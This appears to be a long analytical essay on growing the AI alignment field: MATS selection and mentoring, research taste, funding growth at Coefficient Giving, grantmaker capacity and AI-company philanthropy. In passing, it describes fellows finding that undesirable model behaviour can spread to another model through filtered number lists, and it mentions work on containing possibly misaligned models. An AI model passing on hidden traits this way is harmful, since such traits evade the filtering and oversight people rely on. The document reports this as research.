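MATS has the most detailed records. A commenter on McAleese's first post recalled that it had about 31 fellows and six mentors in the summer of 2022. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, and its job advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) puts its intake at about 300 fellows a year. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of an unsigned set of analyses of its admissions data, reports that completed applications rose from 1,184 for the sixth cohort to 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. The three cohorts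 in between had 878, 1,454 and 1,296.

If the commenter remembers correctly, summer cohorts grew by about 40% a year and the number of mentors doubled every year. That is much faster than the 25% a year in the earlier calculation of mentoring delays, because MATS could recruit mentors who already worked at AI companies, universities and research groups instead of waiting for its own graduates to become senior. The supply of such mentors is limited, since 100 people is already about a sixth of McAleese's technical total. Many mentors also share fellows, so the number of mentors overstates how much supervision is available.

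A newcomer applying to the winter 2027 MATS cohort writes two long answers, takes a 20-minute reasoning test and names two referees. Those who want to do experimental research then take tests of coding and research taste. Applicants who pass choose streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors may interview applicants or set further tests before ranking the ones they want, and MATS matches applicants with mentors using both sides' preferences. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours applying to the winter 2026 cohort without getting an offer, including 13 hours on questions from individual streams.

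MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the summer 2026 applicants through an earlier version of this process.

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by streams | 804 | 36% |
| Tested, interviewed or ranked by a stream | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
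| Offered a place | 126 | 6% |

The last two rows give a rough idea of what more money could do. Mentors ranked 63 people who were put on a waiting list. MATS could therefore have increased its offers by up to 50% and still chosen only people whom a mentor had ranked, if it had enough offices, housing and staff, and if mentors had time for everyone on their lists. To grow tenfold from the same applicants, it would have had to take more than a thousand people whom no mentor had ranked. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that many fellowships don't fill all the places they have, which money for extra places would not change.

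Some of the rejected applicants were probably good. A language model scored the summer applications, and 14 people who failed at that stage went through a separate selection process run by Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Streams later ranked 57% of them, compared with 23% of all the experimental applicants who reached review by streams, according to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*. The group is small and most of the rankings came through Nanda's own process, so this shows only that an experienced researcher wanted people the scoring had rejected.

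The fellowship lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows work full-time and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, with messages in between. The amount and kind of help vary. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, two or three hours a week with the mentor is not uncommon, and fellows spend about a quarter of their time working with or learning from other researchers. In the stream run by Anthropic, staff pitch projects, fellows try some out for about a week, and whoever pitched the chosen project becomes the main supervisor. A MATS research manager also meets most fellows weekly, to help them plan and to notice when they are stuck.

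MATS reports that about 75% of its fellows continue into a paid extension of six to twelve months. Someone who applied by the September 2026 deadline and took the extension would finish between about October 2027 and April 2028. Even if mentors are available, a donor who pays for new places can expect to wait more than a year before most of the fellows look for permanent jobs.

The meetings alone take up little of the field's time. Meeting each of 2,000–2,500 fellows for an hour a week over 10 to 12 weeks takes 20,000 to 30,000 hours, the yearly work of 11 to 17 people. If reading drafts, answering questions and assessing applicants raised the total to five hours a week for each fellow, the work would occupy 55 to 85 people for a year. That is about a tenth of McAleese's technical researchers, and the work would fall on the most experienced of them.

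### What happens to the fellows

MATS has reported that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded organisations in the field. On its current website, it reports that 75% of alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. The second figure covers later cohorts and measures how many alumni work in the field now rather than how many ever entered it, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that MATS is getting worse at placing people.

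Both figures show that most trained people find work, but not how many would have found similar work without MATS. Its fellows were among the strongest of many applicants who already wanted to work on AI safety. If half would have entered the field anyway, a 75% retention rate means the programme added 25 people for every 100 it trained. If 70% would have, it added five, although it might also have made the other 70 better researchers.

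MATS could estimate the difference by comparing where the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list and the 126 who received offers work in two years. Mentors had judged the people on the waiting list good enough to rank, so they resemble those who received offers more closely than the other applicants do. The comparison would be a rougher version of the study of scientists who narrowly won or missed NIH grants. With groups this small, it could detect a gap of about 20 percentage points but probably not one of five.

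Retention at MATS is also a poor guide to other programmes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites retention figures of around 80% for several of them but questions the figures' reliability, and predicts lower retention for shorter and remote fellowships. Even for those who stay, a job in the field is only a first step towards useful research.

There is better evidence that closely supervised newcomers can produce research quickly. More than 80% of the first cohort in Anthropic's fellowship produced papers, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*. In one project Anthropic describes, fellows found that a model trained to love owls could pass on this preference to a second model through lists of numbers, as long as both had started from the same base model. Undesirable behaviour spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data. This result matters for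 anyone who trains one model on another's output. But the fellows had advice from Anthropic's researchers and plenty of computing power, so their success is weak evidence of what another thousand fellows would do without such help.

### Learning research taste

Research taste is largely what separates a promising fellow from someone who can supervise fellows. Nanda, in *My Research Process* (2025), uses the term for judgment throughout a project, including which experiment to run next, whether to believe a result and when to give up, though people often use it more narrowly to mean a talent for picking problems. He says it draws on intuition, explicit knowledge of the subject, a view of what the field needs, and enough conviction to keep going.

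Suppose a newly trained detector seems to recognise when a model is about to say something false. A less experienced researcher might write up the result. A better researcher, who need not be a better programmer, might suspect that the detector is responding to the word "not", which happened to appear more often in the false statements. Spending an afternoon checking could avoid months of work on a mistake.

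Nanda compares developing research taste to training a neural network, since a researcher makes many guesses, sees how they turn out and adjusts. A guess about an experiment may take hours or days to check, but a choice of problem can take months to judge. Someone who finishes a project every six months sees only ten outcomes in five years, and luck affects all of them. In alignment, even a finished project may not show whether the problem was worth choosing, because nobody can yet test the method on the more capable systems it is meant for.

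A mentor can provide an answer sooner. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who did much of the early work on interpretability, suggests in *Research Taste Exercises* that newcomers list their ideas, ask a mentor to score them and discuss the scores they disagree with. Nanda recommends predicting what a mentor will say before asking. A fellow who discussed five ideas a week for 12 weeks would get 60 judgments, far more than finished projects would provide. However, these judgments are the mentor's opinions and include the mentor's mistakes. If a generation of alignment researchers learned taste from a few dozen people with the same blind spot, more training would spread that blind spot to more researchers.

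The best evidence that good teachers matter comes from mathematics. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) studied German departments after the Nazi government dismissed many of their professors. Doctoral students in departments that lost eminent mathematicians did worse than students elsewhere. A one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of a department's professors raised a student's chance of publishing a dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points. The dismissals were unrelated to how promising the students were, so better students choosing better departments can't easily explain the difference. But eminent professors also provide contacts and good topics, and Waldinger's results can't separate the effects of these from the effect of taste.

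MATS's data are mostly about selection. In a random pair of applicants, one whom mentors later ranked and one whom they didn't, the ranked applicant has the higher score on MATS's test of research taste about 63% of the time; chance would give 50%. According to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three earlier cohorts, with fewer than 70 fellows in each calculation. Differences in how much fellows learned could explain some of the remaining variation, but their projects, or how well they got on with their mentors, could explain it just as well. If MATS gave an equivalent taste test at the end of the programme, it could see whether scores had risen, and whether they rose more under some mentors than others.

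### Making supervision go further

Research managers are the most developed way to spread a mentor's time across more fellows. They handle planning, track progress and help fellows explain problems they might not raise with a senior researcher. In a recruitment article by MATS staff, the research manager Daniel Filan wrote that fellows think this help lets them get 18% more done. At that rate, a research manager with about six fellows would add roughly the work of one more fellow. Filan wrote that it was plausible but not obvious that the numbers could be taken at face value. They are the fellows' own guesses, and nobody compared these fellows with others who had no manager.

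Hiring a research manager also adds to supervision if it lets mentors take more fellows. Managers should be easier to recruit than mentors, because they need technical knowledge and some research experience but don't have to be outstanding researchers. Filan himself took a doctorate in AI and then decided that he didn't want a research career. Many people in physics, mathematics and computer science have made the same decision, so employers can recruit from a much larger group than existing alignment researchers. Even so, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes research managers as particularly hard to find. And a manager who can tell that a fellow is behind schedule may not recognize that the project rests on a confused idea.

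Senior scientists from other fields can bring whole groups with them. McAleese's 2025 list includes groups led by Dawn Song, a computer security researcher, with five people working on safety, and Vincent Conitzer, known for his work on game theory, with eight. An established laboratory also has postdocs and doctoral students who can help supervise newcomers. In one of the biosecurity streams in MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the head of a university group offers the fellow one 30-to-60-minute meeting a week, but expects a postdoc or doctoral student to give regular feedback too. A young alignment organisation with one experienced founder and six recent graduates has nobody at that middle level to share the supervision.

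A professor who switches to alignment still has to learn which problems matter, and until then her confidence could lead students in the wrong direction. It would make sense to fund her to work alongside an alignment researcher for a year before asking her to choose projects for others. Some academics won't change jobs but may work on a carefully written problem, especially in mathematics.

### Competing with AI companies

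The third possibility is to hire experienced people away from AI companies, which have more money than most non-profits. Even trainees' stipends differ: in summer 2026 MATS paid fellows $1,250 a week for 12 weeks, plus housing and meals, while AI Safety Tracker's *Anthropic Fellows Program May 2026* lists Anthropic's stipend at $3,850 a week. Over a full year, Anthropic's stipend would come to about $200,000, more than the $150,000–180,000 MATS offers the person who will run its selection of mentors.

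Philanthropists could narrow this gap. MATS is raising its stipend to $19,200 for the winter 2027 cohort. But if non-profits and companies are bidding for the same few experienced people, much of the extra money will go into higher pay, as it did for American physicists in Goolsbee's study. Suppose a non-profit pays an experienced researcher $600,000 a year, enough to hire three people at $200,000. If she was making a company's models more capable, alignment research gains all of her work. If she was already doing alignment research there, the field gains only what she can do better in the new job, such as publishing freely or supervising more newcomers. She may even get less done if she loses access to the company's most advanced models.

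Staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already mentor MATS fellows while keeping their jobs, so the fellowship gets experienced supervisors without having to hire them. This arrangement depends on their employers' consent. Anthropic now has its own fellowship, and OpenAI began a pilot in September 2026. These programmes add places, but they may draw on the same mentors as MATS. They also serve as recruitment, and more than 40% of Anthropic's first cohort joined the company full-time.

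Fellows who learn to train and test large models can use those skills to make models more capable, and a company may move an employee from alignment to capabilities work. Retention figures that record only where former fellows are employed would not show such a move. Some fellows would have worked on capabilities anyway, so the fellowship contributed only whatever extra skill they brought to that work. The harm is greater if a stipend brings someone into AI who would otherwise have stayed in physics, and a company then hires her to work on capabilities.

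The capabilities workforce is also much larger. McAleese cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that over 100,000 people worked on AI capabilities in 2022, though McAleese thought far fewer advanced the state of the art. Either way, ten people moving from alignment to capabilities would hurt alignment more than it helped capabilities, unless they were unusually able. Training programmes could measure the problem by recording what alumni work on, as well as who employs them, for several years. Funders could also guarantee two or three years of pay after a fellowship, so that good researchers don't take capabilities jobs because their alignment grants are about to run out.

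## What happened when alignment funding grew

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and had committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

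This growth is a rough natural experiment that shows what a funder did when it had several times as much to give. Coefficient Giving said it found many opportunities it was excited about and expected to keep turning down good proposals in favour of more important ones. One of its team leaders also said that money was going unspent because there were too few staff to allocate it.

The experiment has no control group, and other things changed along with the money. Better AI models made experimental safety research easier in early 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and the organisation also changed its procedures. The available records cover grants rather than research results, so they are better evidence of whether a funder could place the money than of whether the money produced anything useful.

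### What the totals include

Coefficient Giving's totals include AI security and programmes that bring people into the field, as well as alignment research. Its technical AI safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If the totals include those sums, technical safety funding grew 3.4-fold in a year, while everything else grew 1.6-fold, from $122 million to $194 million. Technical work would then account for 45% of the 2025 total, up from 27% in 2024. At the same share, $1 billion in 2026 would include $450 million for technical work, but a few large grants could easily change the share substantially.

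The growth in 2025 also started from a low base, and part of it was catching up. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in his letter that the technical team had made a slow start before that year.

Funders also commit money before their grantees spend it. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI. If both spend their grants evenly, they will use about $58 million of that $138 million in the first year. When a funder switches to larger and longer grants, its commitments can therefore jump well before the amount of research grows to match.

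### From many small grants to a few very large ones

In 2025 much of the growth came through an open call for proposals on technical safety, on which Coefficient Giving had planned to spend $40 million. The technical team published a detailed list of research directions and simplified its approval process for the call, and by the end of the year it had made more than 200 grants worth $157 million in total. That total includes grants made outside the call, so it doesn't measure exactly how far spending exceeded the plan, but it suggests that many people with worthwhile projects were waiting for money. Berger thought the main limits on technical safety were by then funding and talent, and no longer a lack of useful research directions.

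The average technical grant in 2025 was under $800,000. Grants were much larger in 2026. As of September 2026, Coefficient Giving had made most of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks (which include AI and pandemics) that year. Three of its recent grants total almost $300 million.

| Recipient | Work | Commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Alignment theory and experiments | $160 million | $108 million as a base; $52 million conditional on hiring and computing needs |
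| Redwood Research | Detecting and containing models that may be misaligned | Over $70 million | Two years |
| Epoch AI | Data and analysis on AI progress and its economics | $68 million | Three years |

Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving, received a grant slightly larger than the technical team's total grants in 2025. It plans to use AI systems for part of its theoretical work. When it announced the grant, Resolution said that about a third of the money depends on a combination of successful hiring and its need for computing. When a funder isn't sure how fast an organisation can grow, conditions like these let it promise a large sum without paying out more than the organisation can use.

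If Resolution qualifies for the remaining $52 million, that would show that a new organisation can hire quickly and find uses for computing power, but not that its research is good. Its headcount would also overstate how much it had added to the field if some of its researchers came from other alignment groups.

Redwood and Epoch already had track records that a grantmaker could judge. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. Its new grant from Coefficient Giving is more than double what the funder gave it over the previous four years, and its annual support from the funder has risen at least 2.7-fold. But Epoch measures and analyses AI and doesn't work on aligning it, so its growth is weak evidence of whether alignment researchers can use money at the same rate.

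FAR.AI, another research non-profit, is a smaller example. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, with commitments from several funders, including Coefficient Giving. At the same time, FAR.AI would open a governance research team, hold more workshops and start programmes for at least 20 fellows a year. Doubling the research staff while taking on 20 fellows requires many more hours of supervision. FAR.AI announced the plan before most of the hiring had happened.

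Some of the extra money will go to higher pay and more computing instead of more staff. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget for both, and Resolution offers salaries well above the norm for non-profits and universities, though it won't match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. Suppose an organisation spends $9 million a year on 30 people, at $300,000 each, and $1 million on computing. If its budget doubles to $20 million, and it raises its spending to $400,000 per person and $4 million on computing, it can employ 40 people. That is a third more staff for twice the money, and fewer than the 60 people a funder might expect. Each may get more done with more computing, and the higher pay may attract abler people.

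Grants to American biologists also grew faster in size than in number when the NIH's budget doubled. That record has no equivalent to a new organisation the size of Resolution, and Coefficient Giving is trying to create more such organisations. Through Project Tailwind, it looks for people to found ambitious AI safety projects, especially employees of the leading AI companies. The 2026 grants therefore include both larger sums for known groups and attempts to add new ones. The published totals don't separate the two, so it's hard to tell how many additional good projects the money went to.

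### What grantmakers do with their time

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. He said most of that money was held up because very few people were available to find and check projects. He expected a newly hired grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, those millions would usually sit in an account for another year.

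A grantmaker has to decide whether a proposal addresses a problem that matters, whether the plan could work and whether the applicants can carry it out. The grantmaker may also suggest a different plan or a larger budget. A renewal can be quick, but often involves advice about strategy, introductions to other groups and help with important hires. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues gave the example of a grantmaker who worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of urgent information security problems and on the programmes Heron then set up to address them.

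In active grantmaking, the grantmaker identifies a gap, looks for a founder and helps start the organisation, rather than waiting for a proposal. Muehlhauser said Coefficient Giving had dozens of projects it wanted someone to start, including additional independent auditors of AI companies and better technology for monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

Helping to start a new organisation takes much more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant. Suppose a grantmaker can renew a $10 million grant in two weeks, or $5 million per week of work. For a new organisation, the same person spends two weeks defining the gap, eight looking for a founder and four helping with the launch, for a first grant of $2 million. That is about $143,000 per week, so each dollar takes 35 times as much work. These figures are illustrative, and they leave out searches that never produce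 a founder. Most of the extra work comes at the start, however, and Berger wrote that new grantees could make up for it later by growing into organisations able to use much larger sums.

Coefficient Giving closed one of its later calls for proposals, on AI governance. Muehlhauser said that many important gaps had not attracted good applications, so his team had moved staff from reading proposals to creating projects. He would have preferred to have enough people for both. The closure is evidence of a shortage of staff, but also of a shortage of proposals that the team wanted to fund, because the team would probably have kept the call open if it had been bringing in plenty of excellent projects.

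### Objections to the grantmaker shortage

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker, found the claim hard to reconcile with what he knew of the field. He thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people like him for a month or two, and they give such organisations millions of dollars because the work seems good and underfunded. Alexander argued in reply to Coefficient Giving that a much larger funder should be able to copy this approach if it succeeds, and that the smaller fund should stop using it if it does harm.

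Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It might be looking for other funders to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving. Its plans might be useful but do less good than other grants Coefficient Giving could make. Its need might have arisen soon after its last grant, or it might be waiting for a grantmaker with time to look at it. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five groups, most of them within the past year.

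Only some of these reasons support the claim that a shortage of staff delays funding. If Coefficient Giving hired another grantmaker, an organisation waiting for someone to read its plans would benefit, but one whose plans fall below the funder's standard would only be refused sooner. Muehlhauser gave no figures for how common each case was. A commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving could tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant, which would take little effort and help the smaller fund avoid filling funding gaps that existed for good reasons.

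Alexander offered his list as a quick illustration, and it shows that a modest increase would be easy to place, but not that a very large one would be. The five gifts would total $50 million, a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. Placing $1 billion would take 100 gifts of $10 million each. Some of the $50 million would also have gone to work other than alignment research, since Tarbell supports journalism about AI.

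One commenter replied to Alexander that Coefficient Giving's own early grant to OpenAI looked like a bad mistake in hindsight. A funder worried about paying for something harmful has reason to investigate even projects that seem good, though it has less reason to do so when it has already funded the organisation several times.

Marcus Abramovitch, the reader who had extended McAleese's headcount to about 1,400 people, divided that number by about 50 full-time grantmakers and got 28 workers for each grantmaker. With an average of ten people per organisation, each grantmaker would have only about three organisations to look after. The load might be even lighter, because many of the 1,400 worked for companies or governments and needed no grants.

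The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who doubted the figure of 1,400 also thought the ratio should count everyone who could work on AI safety if funded, including people who had not yet entered the field. Abramovitch objected that almost anyone might count as a potential worker under that definition, and that a surplus of money could equally mean that some grantmakers should leave grantmaking to do safety work themselves.

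Abramovitch's ratio helps test the idea that grantmakers are overloaded with routine renewals. It's less informative about active grantmaking, where an organisation that doesn't exist yet can take more time than ten existing ones. Workload can also be estimated from the amount of money to be granted. If 50 grantmakers had to place $1 billion in a year, each would be responsible for $20 million. At the 2025 average of under $800,000 for a technical grant, each would make about 25 grants, or one every two weeks. If the grants were as large as Redwood's or Epoch's, each would make fewer than one a year.

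The size of grants and the speed of approval therefore matter as much as the number of staff. A commenter asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less thoroughly, and Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker there, answered in June that AI safety funders were already asking for less rigorous investigations than a year before. By September Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needed approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. An initial $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman took 12 days to approve.

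New staff can't explain much of the August total. Applications for the jobs that Muehlhauser advertised closed on 24 May, and an unsuccessful applicant posted the rejection email a month later, so few of the people hired in that round could have been making large grants by August. Faster decisions and bigger grants probably explain most of the total, which suggests that the shortage of grantmakers limited grantmaking less than the May notice implied. Berger had warned in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because some teams would concentrate on starting organisations that could grow later, but within six months his organisation expected to almost triple it.

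Coefficient Giving still described staff time as the main limit on what it could achieve. That can be true even after such an increase, because shorter investigations help most with clearly good proposals and much less with finding a founder for a project nobody has proposed. It will also take years to learn whether the faster grants were worse.

The funder's recruitment resembled that of the research organisations. The May notice said the deadline had been extended because too few people had applied, while the rejection email said there had been more than 1,500 applications. Muehlhauser explained that his team often ended a hiring round with fewer suitable people than it wanted, and left posts empty instead of lowering its standard. He had hired several successful grantmakers straight from university or graduate school, but could take on only so many without additional experienced managers.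 A shortage of supervision therefore limits the growth of the funder as well as its grantees.

Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought the argument depended on whether active grantmaking works. He classified fields by whether they had many or few strong applicants and much or little money, and thought alignment and the rest of AI safety were closest to having few strong applicants and plenty of money. In that situation, more people reading proposals would help little. More people creating projects might help, but Scher suspected this was very hard and said he had not seen evidence that justified confidence in it. He wondered whether ordinary programmes for bringing people into the field would be a better use of the effort.

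Muehlhauser reported strong success with his team's active grantmaking, and Coefficient Giving can name some organisations it helped create. To answer Scher, it would have to publish the failures too, including searches that found no founder and projects that closed. It could then compare what the surviving organisations achieved with what ordinary applicants did for the same money and staff hours.

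### The money that AI companies may bring

Much larger sums may come from people and institutions that own shares in AI companies. In a September 2026 interview with Semafor, Berger estimated that AI wealth would soon add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The estimate covers every cause and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. A rough calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, cited in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, gave at least $37 billion a year. The two figures are close, but both are projections from company valuations.

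Anthropic has since gone public, raising a record $81.3 billion. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading the next day. By 23 November they had closed as high as $97.17 and as low as $87.64, so any estimate of the resulting gifts must be uncertain.

OpenAI had not gone public by the start of December. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not rush, according to *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). In November its president, Greg Brockman, thought it would probably be ready in 2027. The listing is now expected in the first half of that year, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). After investors showed less interest than it had expected, OpenAI had also cut the amount it hoped to raise privately from $30 billion to at most $20 billion,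 and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

Large gifts usually pass through several stages before they pay for research. A donor pledges money by announcing that they intend to give it. A funder commits money by promising a particular sum to a particular recipient, and the recipient spends it later, sometimes over several years. Anthropic has added another stage by moving shares into a fund that has not yet chosen most of its recipients.

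### Pledged, committed and spent

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owns about 26% of the company. Press reports have valued the stake at around $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for OpenAI. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December, the stake would be worth about $325 billion, before any dilution from new shares.

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to two areas, health and what it calls AI resilience. It later said it would invest at least $1 billion in 2026, in areas including life sciences, jobs and community programmes. It had previously given much less, paying out about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer, and granting $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in 2025. On 1 October 2026 it announced another $50 million for 163 non-profits, which its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes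 as providers of local services, arts and journalism.

Alignment would come under AI resilience, a programme led by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. He is responsible for model safety, protecting young users and preparing for biological threats. The foundation has not announced how much of the $25 billion will go to any of these. Its 2024 grants included $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on aligning systems more capable than people, and $1 million to an AI safety fund that has since closed.

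Anthropic has gone further than a pledge by putting 846.8 million shares into its wholly owned Public Benefit Fund. That is 5% of the company, counting shares it may still have to issue. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) calculates that they were worth about $74 billion on 23 November. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic has not said when the fund will start to distribute money.

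The company's stated plans for the fund are not encouraging for outside alignment groups. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company will continue its AI safety and interpretability research internally and wants the fund to make other kinds of giving possible. The use it has mentioned is helping people cope with AI's effects on jobs. The fund could still support independent alignment research, but no particular part of the $74 billion can be counted as alignment money.

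Anthropic's employees have more freedom to choose. About half of them pledge shares to charity through a matching scheme, in which the company adds three shares for each one from longer-serving staff and one for each one from newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. The seven founders have separately said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. In its filing, Anthropic calls those pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

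| Source | Amount | State in late 2026 | Set aside for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | Committed, partly spent | Part of the $157 million for technical safety |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $1 billion | Largely committed by September or expected by December | Resolution's $160 million and an unpublished share of the rest |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Pledged | No amount announced |
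| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion in shares | Set aside, with no timetable | No amount announced |
| Anthropic employees and company matching | $76 billion at $95 a share | Pledged; depends on the share price | Employees choose |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at $83 a share | Pledged, revocable | No amount announced |

Anthropic's other recent commitments also went elsewhere. It promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at non-profits to help those organisations use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Donors among its staff have other interests too, and charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same money. Several of these charities can grow faster than a research field. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor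 households, has growth plans that include buying more mobile phones on which people can receive the payments.

Even a small share of AI philanthropy would be a lot of money for alignment. If donors gave 1% of Berger's $40 billion to the field, it would receive $400 million a year. At 2.5% it would receive $1 billion, as much as Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026 to technical safety, security and field-building together. These percentages are illustrative, since the pledges don't set a share for alignment. Alignment organisations planning for growth therefore don't know whether funding will rise slightly or to several times today's level.

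The money will also take time to arrive. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to keep some of theirs until November. Employees who use donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money already given to charity, can wait as long as they like before choosing recipients, because the law doesn't require these funds to pay out a minimum each year.

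Coefficient Giving is enlarging the organisations it already supports in the meantime, because it thinks they need time to hire and plan before they can use bigger gifts well. This makes sense if the money comes, and a two- or three-year grant protects an organisation for a while if the money is late. A group that hired on the basis of a founder's revocable pledge would not have that protection, and could lose the funding it was counting on, as FTX's grantees did in 2022.

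## Whether extra money buys useful research while the problem is unclear

Mentors and grantmakers should become less scarce as people gain experience. The most pessimistic argument about alignment funding is that researchers disagree about what would count as aligning a very capable AI system, and more staff might not settle that disagreement. A funder therefore can't easily tell which projects bring that result closer. The Manhattan Project's planners could at least rely on settled fission physics, but alignment funders have nothing similar. They could spend ten times as much and mostly attract people who are good at making their work look useful.

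### Recognising an expert without being one

John Wentworth, who reported in 2023 that alignment grants had run short, had been making a version of this argument for years. His main example comes from 1774, when Louis XV of France died of smallpox despite having some of Europe's most respected doctors. That year an English farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his wife and two children from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox. A large reward might have brought Jesty to the French court, but it would also have brought many healers with useless remedies. The king could not have told Jesty from the others, and his doctors would probably have warned him against Jesty.

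Wentworth argued in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020) that somebody may know how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years, but Jeff Bezos can't distinguish that person from the thousands who wrongly believe they know.

Readers pointed out that a rich person can pay for tests. Louis could have funded a trial of cowpox if he had known about trials. Other readers suggested bets, or public contests like the duels in which sixteenth-century mathematicians solved each other's problems. Wentworth answered that such tests reward whatever is easy to demonstrate. A lockpicker can prove that a lock is weak, but that helps little if burglars will come in through the window. In his view, funders need expertise most when choosing which questions to ask, which has to happen before a contest can begin.

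One reader described how an outsider can check an expert's claim. A colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend says they differ. He hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. If she could see no difference, she would answer correctly ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so he can confirm her claim without seeing the colours. The test works because they agree in advance on what she is claiming, an agreement that alignment funders often lack.

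### How an inflow of money could make a field worse

In the discussion under Wentworth's 2023 post, a reader asked how $100 billion a year for alignment could slow the field down. Wentworth answered that if the money came from government, a politician who knows nothing about the subject would share it out for political reasons or follow the advice of recognised experts. Applicants would learn to offer what those people reward, such as ties to a respected university or a long list of papers. Wentworth expected projects that were about alignment only in name to grow quickly to more than 90% of the field.

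The new majority would then review papers, advise funders and train newcomers. Wentworth thinks that the typical researcher, rather than the best one, determines which ideas spread through a field. His example was psychology, where many well-known findings failed when others repeated the experiments, because most psychologists did not know enough statistics to spot weak studies. He expected that in alignment, good researchers would have trouble finding one another and a funder who consulted a random expert would usually get bad advice.

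Wentworth compared this with cancer research, which politicians have favoured over other branches of medicine. Cancer drugs pass clinical trials less often than other drugs. Judging by eye from one chart of pass rates, he guessed that a tenfold cut in cancer funding might bring the rate back to normal and do patients little harm. He acknowledged that the chart did not show that most cancer research is useless. Cancer research has still made steady progress, because trials eventually show which treatments work. Alignment researchers have no such test, so he thought they would waste more of the money.

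A simple calculation shows which parts of this argument matter most. Suppose, for illustration, that a field produces 300 proposals, of which 100 are good, and reviewers approve 80% of the good ones and 20% of the rest. New money attracts another 2,700 proposals, of which 270 are good. The table shows what a funder would get with reviewers of different quality.

| Situation | Good projects funded | Other projects funded | Grants paid for each good project |
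|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inflow | 80 | 40 | 1.5 |
| After, with equally accurate reviewers | 296 | 526 | 2.8 |
| After, with reviewers who approve 27% of everything | 100 | 710 | 8.1 |
| After, with reviewers who approve 10% of good projects and 30% of the rest | 37 | 789 | 22 |

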